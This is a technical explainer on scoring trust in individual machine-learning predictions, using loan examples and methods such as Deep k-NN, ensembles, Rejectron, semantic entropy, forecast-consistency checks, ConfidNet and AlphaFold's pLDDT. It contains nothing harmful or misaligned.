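The reviewer's concern about distance is easy to demonstrate on a loan table. Suppose a model predicts repayment for a new applicant. The nearest repaid loan differs from the application by \$1,000 in income and 1 year in the current job, and the nearest default by \$500 and 10 years. With income in dollars, the distances are about 1,000 and 500, so the trust score is 0.5. With income in thousands of dollars, they are about 1.4 and 10, and the score is 7.1. (In this example, no other loan becomes closer after the change.)

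Dividing each attribute by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but it still gives an irrelevant attribute, such as the day of the month the person applied, as much weight as income. A lender can instead learn the distance from the labels. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2025) discusses how random forests do this. A forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts applications into small groups called leaves. If two applications land in the same leaf in 60 of 100 trees, their similarity is 0.6. The trees split mostly on attributes that help predict repayment, so irrelevant attributes have little influence on the similarity.

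Once the attributes are on a sensible scale, the exact distance measure may matter less. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022), which rates predictions by the data around them, reports consistent results across several well-known measures.

### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, use every layer of a network, so they don't have to choose one. At each layer, they find the $k$ training examples whose values are most similar to those of the new input. For each possible class, they then count the neighbours with a different label and add up the counts over the layers.

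| Layer | Neighbours that repaid | Neighbours that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 3 |

The count against repayment is 3 and the count against default is 12. The method compares these counts with those of labelled cases held out from training. If 20 of 100 such cases have a count of 3 or more against their true class, repayment gets a conformal p-value of 0.20. The method predicts the class with the highest p-value, and that value is the prediction's *credibility*. Here the neighbours in the last layer all support repayment, but conflicting neighbours in earlier layers lower the credibility.

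Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer on images of handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original networks' accuracy. On images of letters, the digit network's average softmax confidence was 33%, while the average credibility was 6%. On photographs of objects and animals, the house-number network's averages were 52% and 15%.

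Credibility and softmax confidence use different scales, so these averages don't show that credibility is better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Softmax confidence was also much lower on the unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, where it was almost always above 80%. On familiar images, accuracy tracked softmax confidence more closely than it tracked credibility.

An advantage of the method is that a person can look at the neighbours and judge whether the similarity is relevant. A well-known image classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, often with a similar ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbours were now images of tennis players dressed in white on green lawns.

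### Accuracy on nearby cases

Besides looking at the labels of similar training examples, one can check how accurate the model was on them. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) uses two principles to judge individual predictions. The *density principle* requires the new input to be close to the training data, and the *local fit principle* requires the model to have been accurate on the closest training points. *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (2019) relates its uncertainty score to the same two criteria.

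The weather paper checks local fit by averaging the model's absolute errors on three nearby training points. It flags the forecast if the average reaches twice the 90th percentile of all training errors. Suppose that percentile is 1.5 °C, so the threshold is 3.0 °C. If the errors on the three points are 1, 2 and 7 °C, they average 3.3 °C and the forecast is flagged.

However, held-out cases give a fairer estimate for this check than training points, because the model has already adapted to its training points. A model that reproduces all its training labels has no errors on those points, so the check would never flag anything.

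*Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* converts density into an outlier probability between 0 and 1. The method measures the distance from each training row to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, then computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances. A new input whose distance is $r$ has an outlier probability of $\Phi\left((r - \mu)/\sigma\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the paper's small example with ten rows and $k = 2$, $\mu$ is 0.190 and $\sigma$ is about 0.073. A new input with $r = 0.30$ is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so its outlier probability is 0.93.

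Local accuracy is the share of nearby held-out cases that the model got right. The simplest way to combine the two numbers is to multiply local accuracy by 1 minus the outlier probability. The table does this for four invented applicants.

| Applicant | Distance $r$ | Outlier probability | Right on 10 nearest held-out cases | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.17 | 9 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.17 | 5 | 0.42 |
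| C | 0.19 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.93 | 9 | 0.06 |

The product isn't a good trust score because it rates applicant C barely higher than B. C is typical of the training data, and the model was right on nine of ten similar cases, but it did no better than chance on cases similar to B. Separate limits work better here. Flagging applicants with an outlier probability above 0.9 or a local accuracy below 0.8 would flag B and D and pass A and C.

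Ten cases also give a noisy estimate. Where the model's true accuracy is 90%, it gets seven or fewer of ten cases right about 7% of the time. Using more neighbours reduces the noise but brings in less similar cases.

### Tests on modern features

For tables of business data, the best evidence still seems to be the 2018 experiments. Recent tests mostly use the features of large networks. In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) computed the Jiang trust score on the last features of several image classifiers, without removing isolated examples. They compared it with the true class's rank in the classifier's predictions, where rank 1 means the prediction was right. The true class tended to rank nearer the top when the trust score was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.53 on ImageNet and −0.43 on Places365, a set of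 scene photographs. On versions in which some classes had only five training images, the correlations were −0.47 and −0.29. Part of this drop could be because the nearest example of a class with few images may be far away even when the prediction is right. These correlations don't show whether the trust score adds any information beyond the classifier's confidence.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared the distance from a new image's features to training examples of the predicted class with the distance to training examples of all classes. Used alone, the predicted-class distance had an AUROC for detecting errors 5.6 percentage points higher than the all-class distance. This advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when the distance was combined with softmax confidence, because the confidence already contains most of the information in the classes' positions.

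Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most and measures distances in the remaining ones. It uses only training images that the network classified correctly, and takes the distance to the 100th nearest example of the predicted class. It then converts distance and confidence to percentiles. Let $s_r$ be the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance than the new image, and $s_m$ the corresponding percentile for confidence. The combined score is

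$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$$

Suppose $w = 0.8$ and two predictions both have $s_m = 0.5$. If the first has $s_r = 0.6$ and the second has $s_r = 0.02$, their scores are −0.66 and −1.34. The second ranks lower because its image has unusual features, even though both predictions have the same confidence.

CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of a network and a type of shifted image. Matching is easy, since a weight of $w = 1$ would reproduce the ranking by confidence. The gains were largest on natural changes, such as artistic renderings of familiar objects, and for networks whose confidence ranked errors poorly. For two versions of the same network, the AUROC rose by 0.42 points for the version whose confidence ranked errors worse and by 0.08 points for the other. On deliberately difficult natural photographs, comparing with the predicted class improved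 the ranking for every network, while comparing with all classes worsened it for one.

Distances can also be used to rate predictions of quantities. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) studies models that predict how gene activity changes after an intervention on a cell. It uses the distance from the predicted response to the nearest response in the training data as a confidence score. It also tests 24 other ways to summarise the distances. Counting the neighbours within a fixed radius added a little information, but between 32% and 96% of the new cases had no neighbour within that radius.

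### When the neighbours' labels are out of date

All these methods assume that the stored labels still describe the present. Under a pure concept shift, the model and the neighbours become outdated together. If nine of the ten most similar past borrowers repaid, the neighbours support a prediction of repayment, even if half of such borrowers would now default. Local accuracy fails in the same way, because it compares the model's predictions with old labels.

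Scattered wrong labels are easier to handle. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) considers a network trained on CIFAR-10 after someone has relabelled 20% of the dogs as cats, and conjectures that it will classify roughly 20% of new dogs as cats. Counting the labels of many neighbours can catch these errors, since about 80% of the similar training images are still labelled "dog". The Jiang trust score may miss them. The 1,000 relabelled dogs are probably too numerous to be treated as isolated, and the wrong answer "cat" scores above 1 whenever one of them is the closest training image.

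A lender can look for suspect labels before using them. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) compares each stored label with those of the ten nearest examples, giving closer ones more weight. For example, three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 would have weights proportional to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If only the closest one has the same label, the agreement is 1/1.75, or 57%. Jiang and colleagues' published code has a similar option, which they did not test. Neither check helps if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed for a whole group, because the old labels in that group all still match.

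More recent cases can help. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing benchmark scores of AI models from a table of known scores. Predictions for newer models were more accurate when the table included recent models than when it held only the oldest third. The paper tested predictions rather than trust scores, but a trust score that relies on old cases is probably also less accurate for newer ones.

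One could therefore give recent neighbours more weight. Suppose a lender makes three-year loans, and an applicant has ten labelled neighbours. Eight received their loans five years ago and repaid, and two received theirs one year ago and defaulted. If all ten count equally, support for repayment is 80%. If a loan's weight halves every two years, each older loan has a weight of 0.18 and each recent one 0.71, and support for repayment falls to 50%.

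That drop may be spurious, because the only year-old loans with labels so far are defaults. The lender can avoid this bias by comparing older and recent loans on the share of similar borrowers who defaulted within the first year. Both groups have complete records for that period, so a higher share among the recent loans would be evidence of change, although ten neighbours are far too few to establish it.

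## Does the answer survive a change of model, data or input?

A prediction deserves less trust if something that should not matter changes it. Suppose a bank trains two models of the same kind on the same past loans, changing only the random seed. If one model predicts that an applicant will repay and the other that she will default, the past loans don't determine the answer for her. One can test for such changes by varying the model, the training data or the input, without knowing the true answer.

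### Five models, one applicant

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately for the same task, often from different random starting points. Its prediction is the average of their probabilities. To measure how far the models disagree, one uses *entropy*, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If $p_m$ are the probabilities from model $m$ out of $M$ models, and $\bar p$ is their average, then

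$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The last term, called *mutual information*, is zero if all the models give the same probabilities. The table shows the probabilities of repayment that five invented models give for two applicants.

| Applicant | Five models | Average | Total | Noise | Disagreement |
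|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.90, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.172 | 0.501 |

The models all estimate that about four in ten borrowers like A default, so data on more loans like hers would probably not make the prediction surer. For B, most of the models make confident predictions, but these conflict, and data on more loans like his could show which are right.

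Using disagreement alone as the trust score would put A at the top of the list, although her prediction has a 40% chance of being wrong. Someone who wants few errors should rank predictions by their expected loss, which is the sum of the true noise and the true regret (the part of the loss that the best possible predictor would avoid). Paplhám and colleagues prove that someone who also wants to limit regret should give it more weight than the noise, but should ignore the noise only if regret is all that matters. An ensemble's two terms are only estimates of the true noise and regret.

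When the prediction is a number, the spread of the models' answers serves the same purpose. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* measures how much several predictors of a missing benchmark score disagree, and combines this with how much data in the table supports the prediction.

The models also have to differ enough. Rabanser and Papernot got their largest improvement in ranking by averaging five separately trained networks. Kalita and Singh used less compute by putting five final layers on top of one shared network, but the AUROC for detecting errors rose only from 0.851 to 0.854. If the shared network gives two different images almost the same features, none of the five final layers can separate them.

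### Searching for a model that disagrees

Five random starts may all miss a model that fits the data equally well and gives a different answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, search for such models deliberately. Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses the labelled training examples and a batch of new inputs without labels:

1. Train a classifier $h$.
2. Among all classifiers of the same type, find one that agrees with $h$ on every training example but contradicts it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
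3. If it contradicts $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the new inputs, abstain wherever the two differ, and repeat step 2 on the remaining inputs.
4. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ for every input that remains.

Suppose a pump works between two unknown temperatures. It ran at 5, 12 and 20 °C and failed at −10 and 40 °C. Every working range that fits these records starts between −10 and 5 °C and ends between 20 and 40 °C, so two models that fit them can disagree only in those gaps. Fariha and colleagues call such inputs unsafe. Rejectron abstains in a gap if enough of the new inputs fall where two models disagree.

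The guarantee involves the *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of points that this type of classifier can label in every possible way. With $n$ training examples and $n$ new inputs, define

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

If the user sets $\epsilon = \epsilon^*$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the algorithm accepts and misclassifies at most $2\epsilon^*$ of the new inputs, and it rejects at most $\epsilon^*$ of inputs that resemble the training data. This holds even if the new inputs come from a completely different distribution.

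This works because the true rule fits all the training examples. If $h$ were wrong on many accepted inputs, the true rule would contradict it there, and step 2 would have found a contradiction at least that large. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs of the same kind.

The theorem's guarantee is weak unless the number of examples is very large. With $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$ and 100,000 examples, $\epsilon^*$ is about 0.10, so up to 20% of the new inputs could be accepted and wrong. With ten million examples, that limit falls to 2.3%. The limit is a share of all new inputs, so the error rate among accepted predictions can be higher. If the algorithm accepts only 10% of inputs, and 2% of all inputs are accepted and wrong, then 20% of the accepted predictions are wrong.

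Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true rule belongs to the chosen type of classifier, has no noise and stays the same after training. If even the best classifier of that type is wrong on a share $\eta$ of cases, no algorithm can guarantee that the total of errors and rejections stays below a multiple of $\sqrt{\eta}$. Ignoring constants, 4% noise would make that limit 20%. Loan outcomes are much noisier than that, so the guarantee suits tasks such as reading printed characters better than lending.

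### Retraining without retraining

The *bootstrap* tests whether a prediction depends on which examples happened to be in the training data. A lender with $n$ old loans draws $n$ of them at random with replacement, so that some loans occur more than once and others not at all, and trains a model on this resample. The lender repeats this a hundred times, training a hundred models, and measures how much their predictions for one applicant vary.

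Schulam and Saria's method in *Can You Trust This Prediction?* estimates what each resample would have done to an existing model. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model's parameters and $w_i$ the number of times example $i$ occurs in the resample. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of that example's loss, which shows how the loss changes with each parameter, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The new parameters are then approximately

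$$\theta^* \approx \hat\theta - H^{-1}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,g_i$$

For example, a model that predicts the same delay for every flight, trained by least squares on delays of 10, 20 and 60 minutes, predicts their mean, 30. One resample contains the 10 once, the 60 twice and the 20 not at all. With a loss of $\tfrac12(y - \theta)^2$ per flight, the gradients at $\theta = 30$ are 20, 10 and −30, and $H$ is 3. The formula gives $30 - (0 - 10 - 30)/3 = 43.3$, the mean of 10, 60 and 60. The formula is exact for this model but only approximate for a neural network.

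The trust score comes from the spread of the predictions over many such resamples. With plenty of training data, and for common losses, the variance is roughly

$$\sigma^2(x) \approx \sum_i r_i^2\,k(x, x_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the model's error on training example $i$ and $k$ measures how similar that example is to $x$ from the model's gradients. The prediction therefore gets a low trust score if the model made large errors on similar training examples. Unlike the neighbour methods, this one doesn't require the user to choose a distance.

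If a regression network reproduces all its training labels, every $r_i$ is zero, so the formula gives an estimated variance of zero for every new input, however strange. This is a weakness because actually retraining the network from new starting points could still give different predictions.

Schulam and Saria tested the method on eight small regression datasets, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. It detected large errors better than three other methods for already trained models, on most datasets and for most definitions of "large". One of those methods scored each input by the density of nearby training data. But on data from a power plant, no method reached an AUROC of 0.56.

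Schulam and Saria also compared their predicted distributions with published results for ensembles of networks. On the four datasets where they trained on 90% of the data, the ensembles did better, narrowly for house prices and by a wide margin for the resistance of yacht hulls. The method is hard to apply to large models because $H$ has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with a million parameters would need a trillion entries. They suggest ways to avoid storing these entries but did not test any.

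### Small changes to the input

If adding \$10 to an applicant's income turns a predicted repayment into a predicted default, the lender has reason to doubt the prediction. But which changes should one try? Chamon, Paternain and Ribeiro (2020), in *Trust but Verify*, let the model determine the change. For the original input $x^o$, their method looks for a modified input $x$ that minimises

$$\|x - x^o\|^2 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_k \ell_k(x)^2$$

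where $\ell_k(x)$ is the model's loss if the true class were $k$, and $\gamma$ controls how large a change is acceptable. The losses at the modified input then rank the classes by credibility. The method works on any trained model with usable gradients and needs no training data.

With the usual loss, $-\ln p_k$, a very confident prediction has a large loss for the other class, so the method moves the input towards where the model is less confident. For example, a model might predict repayment for two applicants with confidence 0.999, which corresponds to a gap of 6.9 between the raw scores. Changing the input by one unit closes the gap by 0.5 for the first applicant and by 5 for the second. With $\gamma = 1$, the confidence at the modified input is 0.996 for the first applicant and 0.58 for the second. As with nearest neighbours, the result depends on the units of the inputs.

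Kalita and Singh's consistency score, which was worse than confidence at ranking errors on clean images, measures how well a prediction survives mild changes to the image. They altered each image in six ways: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, slight noise, slight blur and compression. The score averages two numbers, the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same and 1 minus the average shift in confidence. If five of the six changes preserve the class and confidence moves by 0.05 on average, the score is $(0.83 + 0.95)/2 = 0.89$.

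The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors on unaltered test images.

| Image classifiers | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Share of unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, new last layer | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers, new last layer | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed designs | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |

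An inequality explains most of this. Let $\gamma(x)$ now be the gap between the two highest raw scores and $\Delta$ the list of changes in all the raw scores. An alteration can change the predicted class only if

$$\gamma(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

A rival class overtakes the top class only if a rise in its score, a fall in the top score, or both together close the gap $\gamma(x)$ between them. If the gap is 3, the change in scores must have a Euclidean length of at least $3/\sqrt2$, or about 2.12. The model's ordinary output already contains this gap, so consistency can add information only if, among predictions with the same raw scores, the scores of wrong predictions change differently from those of right ones. On clean images there was little such difference. Among predictions with confidence of at least 0.90, the share of unchanged answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.508,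 where 0.5 is chance level.

Averaging confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of an image worked better than counting disagreements. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, the average had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for confidence on the original image. Averaging made no difference for the thirteen mixed designs.

Consistency helps when a corrupted input makes the model's confidence unreliable. On noisy images, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably came from the noise. A score based on blurring alone had an AUROC of 0.878 on these images, compared with 0.753 for the gap. But a user has to know that noise is the problem. Adding the consistency measures to confidence raised the AUROC by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination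 on labelled images with the same noise, but by only 0.002 when they fitted it on other kinds of corruption.

The inequality also gives a test that needs little computation and no labels. The test alters a sample of unlabelled images, computes $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|$ for the largest change to each, and takes roughly the 95th percentile as a threshold. A new image passes if its gap exceeds the threshold. If it comes from the same distribution as the sample, the chance that it passes and that one of the six alterations still changes its class is at most 5%. On average, 23% of images passed, and the classifiers were right on 98.9% of those and 82.6% of the rest. The guarantee covers only stability. Accuracy was higher among the images that passed because the classifiers are most confident on images with large gaps.

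### Asking a language model again

A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so a user can test an answer by asking the same question several times. Comparing the replies word for word would exaggerate how much they disagree. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think", which give the same answer to a question about the capital of France.

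*Semantic entropy* compares meanings instead. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a simple version, which samples $K$ answers and puts two in the same cluster if a second model judges that each implies the other. Each cluster's probability is its share of the answers, and the score is the entropy of these probabilities. If six of ten answers mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten mean Paris, it is zero. Other versions weight each answer by the probability the model assigned to it.

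According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that semantic entropy works on new questions and detects *confabulations*, the false answers that a model makes up more or less arbitrarily. Confabulations therefore tend to vary from sample to sample. A false answer that the model repeats every time gets a semantic entropy of zero, the same as a reliable one.

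A model's sampled answers often agree even when they are wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often all the sampled answers had the same meaning on questions that a model had answered wrongly. The share was 39% on a set of ambiguous questions and 99% on summaries of financial documents. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong. *HACK* (2025) found more false answers with low semantic entropy after lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5, which makes sampling less random.

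When a model's answers all agree in meaning, the probabilities of the individual words can help identify false answers. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, a score based on these probabilities was typically higher for false answers than for correct ones in such cases on six of seven datasets. However, between 21% and 56% of these false answers were more certain by this score than the median correct one.

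### Forecasts that have to fit together

Another way to test a language model is to ask it related questions. If it gives a 50% chance that a candidate will win an election and a 70% chance that someone else will, at least one forecast must be wrong, and nobody has to wait for the election to know it. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test ten such rules of probability. One of them requires that

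$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$$

A forecaster that gives a party a 50% chance of winning, and a 40% chance of cutting taxes if it wins, should give a 20% chance to the party winning and cutting taxes.

To measure how badly forecasts break a rule, Paleka and colleagues treat them as prices for bets. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell a \$1 bet on each for \$0.60, collect \$1.20 and pay out at most \$1. The measure is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee in a standard kind of market. For an event with forecast $p$ and its opposite with forecast $q$, it is

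$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 score 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057. Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.10, but the measure penalises errors more heavily near 0 and 1.

The researchers tested forecasters built on eight language models, using events from mid-2024 that none of the models could have seen in training. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

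| Measure | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability, as above | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a college-level knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional rule predicted accuracy very well, while some other rules were useless on news questions. Together, the ten rules predicted accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary knowledge test did, which suggests that much of the correlation arises because stronger models are better at both following the rules and forecasting accurately. The correlations compare whole forecasters, so they don't show which of one model's forecasts to doubt. A broken rule alone doesn't show which of the related forecasts is wrong.

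Passing the checks is weak evidence that forecasts are accurate. A forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies both rules at the top of the table. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey particular rules, the forecasts became more consistent with those rules but not reliably more accurate.

Newer work partly changes this picture. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) again finds that more coherent models tend to be more accurate, here on stock-market forecasts. It also finds that even models that do well on simple relations become less coherent on more complex ones. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which training a model on the outcomes of past forecasts also made it more consistent, though the training did not aim at consistency. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reconciles related forecasts using the model's written reasoning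 as well as its probabilities, and reports that both consistency and accuracy improved.

### Errors that every version shares

All these tests miss an error unless it disappears in at least some versions. Suppose five models are each wrong on 10% of loan applications. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on one application in 100,000. But suppose 8% of applications come from a group of borrowers whose old loans a clerk wrongly recorded as repaid. All five models learn the same false pattern and are wrong on the whole group. Even if their few other errors are independent, they are wrong together on about 8% of applications.

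The five models then agree on about 90% of applications, and nearly 9% of these unanimous predictions are wrong, hardly better than a single model's 10% error rate. The majority is right on almost all of the remaining applications, where the models disagree. A lender who reviewed only the disagreements would check about 100 predictions per thousand and find almost none of the majority's errors.

Resampling the same loans would not help, because most resamples would contain the same false records. Rejectron would fail too, because its guarantee holds only if the true rule fits the training labels. A concept shift has the same effect, because every model trained on the old loans learns the old relation.

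Kalita and Singh produced errors of this kind by cutting the number of bird and cat images used to train a CIFAR-10 classifier to 2% of the original. The classifier learned that birds and cats were rare, and the share of new birds and cats that it recognised fell from 77% to 9%. It still gave consistent answers for these images, though most were now wrong. On average, 82% of the small alterations left its answers unchanged, compared with 87% before.

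They found similar behaviour on retinal scans, where images of drusen, a type of deposit, made up 8% of the training set and a quarter of the test set. On average, classifiers recognised only 14% of drusen cases. Adjusting the raw scores for the true frequency of each diagnosis in the test set raised this to 53%, but a clinic would need a source for those frequencies other than the classifier's consistency.

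## Can a second model predict the first one's errors?

A record of past mistakes can reveal errors that all members of an ensemble share. If a lender's model predicted repayment for 400 seasonal workers and 100 of them defaulted, a second model can learn that such predictions deserve less trust, however confident the first model was.

To build such an *error predictor*, the lender collects old predictions whose labels have arrived and records how wrong each one was. It trains a second model to estimate that error from information available at the time of the prediction, such as the application and the first model's confidence or internal features. It then runs the second model on new, unlabeled applications. If the training target is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, a flexible second model would approach the ideal trust score, the true chance of error, given unlimited data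 and conditions that never changed. In practice, the lender has only a small number of old errors to learn from.

### Too few errors

The loans that trained the first model are poor training data for an error predictor, because the model may make far fewer errors on them than on new applications. A model trained on 10,000 ended loans might fit them so closely that it gets 9,950 right, yet be wrong on 10% of new applications. An error predictor trained on the same loans would learn that the model is almost never wrong. The 50 errors may also be untypical, for example because a clerk recorded those loans wrongly.

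Holding out 1,000 loans from the first model's training gives about 100 errors like those the lender will see later, which is not many for an error predictor to learn from. Suppose 20 of the held-out applicants are seasonal workers and the model is wrong on five of them. If its true error rate for this group were the usual 10%, it would still make five or more errors about 4% of the time. The error predictor may be searching through 50 groups of this size, and about two of them would look this bad by luck, so the five errors are weak evidence of a problem with seasonal workers. If the first model were wrong only 1% of the time, the held-out loans would contain only about ten errors.

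A lender can collect more errors to train the second model on by splitting the loans into ten parts, training the first model on nine, predicting the tenth, and repeating this until every loan has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. This yields about 1,000 errors but takes ten training runs, and the errors come from ten slightly different models, none of which the lender deploys.

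### Learning the probability of the true class

Another way to learn more from few errors is to train the second model on a graded target. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, use the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. For the applicant with predicted probabilities of 0.67 for repayment on time, 0.24 for late repayment and 0.09 for default, the classifier's confidence is 0.67 whatever happens. The true-class probability is 0.67 if she repays on time, 0.24 if she repays late and 0.09 if she defaults, so a worse error gives a lower target.

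If the model assigns the true class a probability above 1/2, the prediction is right because no other class can have a higher probability. If the true class's probability is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the prediction is wrong because some other class must be above $1/K$ for the total to reach 1. Between $1/K$ and 1/2, the prediction can be right or wrong.

These guarantees apply to the actual true-class probability, which nobody can compute without the label. Corbière and colleagues' second network, ConfidNet, estimates it. ConfidNet minimises the squared error of its estimates, so its ideal output is the average

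$$c(x) = \sum_k P(y = k \mid x)\,p_k(x)$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $k$. Consider again the lender whose predictions with confidence 0.90 are right for 98% of salaried applicants and 82% of self-employed ones. With two classes, the ideal output is 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.884 for the salaried and 0.756 for the self-employed, so it separates two groups that confidence treats alike.

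Training the second model to predict the probability that the first model gave the true class can also put predictions in the wrong order. With two classes, a prediction with confidence 0.60 that is right 90% of the time gets an average target of 0.58, while one with confidence 0.95 that is right 70% of the time gets 0.68. A plain right-or-wrong target is therefore better in theory, but it gave slightly worse results on the two image collections for which Corbière and colleagues report the comparison. They suggest that the graded target helps because it carries more information about each example when errors are scarce.

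ConfidNet consists of five layers attached to the classifier's last internal features. The researchers first train these layers while keeping the classifier fixed. They then copy the classifier's feature-extraction layers and adjust only the copy, so the original predictions don't change.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors. This is roughly the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, averaged over thresholds. Flagging predictions at random would score about the classifier's error rate. The last two columns show ConfidNet trained on the classifier's own training images and on a held-out 10%.

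| Images | Softmax confidence | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 37.7% | 57.3% | 33.4% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 35.1% | 43.9% | 34.2% |
| House numbers | 48.2% | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 73.7% | 73.9% |
| Road scenes, pixel by pixel | 48.5% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

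Training ConfidNet on held-out images is better in principle, but it did worse than using the classifier's own training images in five of the six cases, and in three of those ConfidNet fell below plain confidence. The held-out images probably contained too few errors. A tenth of the digit collection's 60,000 training images is 6,000, and a network that is right on more than 97% of those makes fewer than 180 errors. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of the held-out ones. The held-out images there contained many more errors, and training on them helped slightly. Corbière and colleagues expect the same for other classifiers of low or middling accuracy. Loan models often fall in that group, so a lender should probably still hold data out.

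On the harder datasets, ConfidNet detected errors only slightly better than the model's own confidence did. The AUROC rose from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.857 to 0.863 on CIFAR-100. On Jaeger and colleagues' camera-trap photographs, ConfidNet did much worse than confidence.

### AlphaFold's score for each residue

Biology offers a much larger test of a learned trust score. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or *residues*, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months to years. AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of residues. Biologists can look up its predictions for about 200 million sequences, most of which no experiment has checked. AlphaFold also gives each residue a trust score from 0 to 100, called *pLDDT* (predicted local distance difference test).

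The quantity behind the name measures whether a residue has the right distances to its neighbours. As *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* describes it, one takes the pairs of atoms that lie close together in the true structure and counts the share whose distance the prediction preserves to within a tolerance $\delta$. The score averages this share over four tolerances, in ångströms (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre):

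$$\text{LDDT} = \frac{100}{4}\sum_{\delta \in \{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \text{share of distances preserved to within } \delta$$

If a residue has 20 such distances and the prediction preserves 12, 16, 18 and 20 of them at the four tolerances, the residue scores 82.5.

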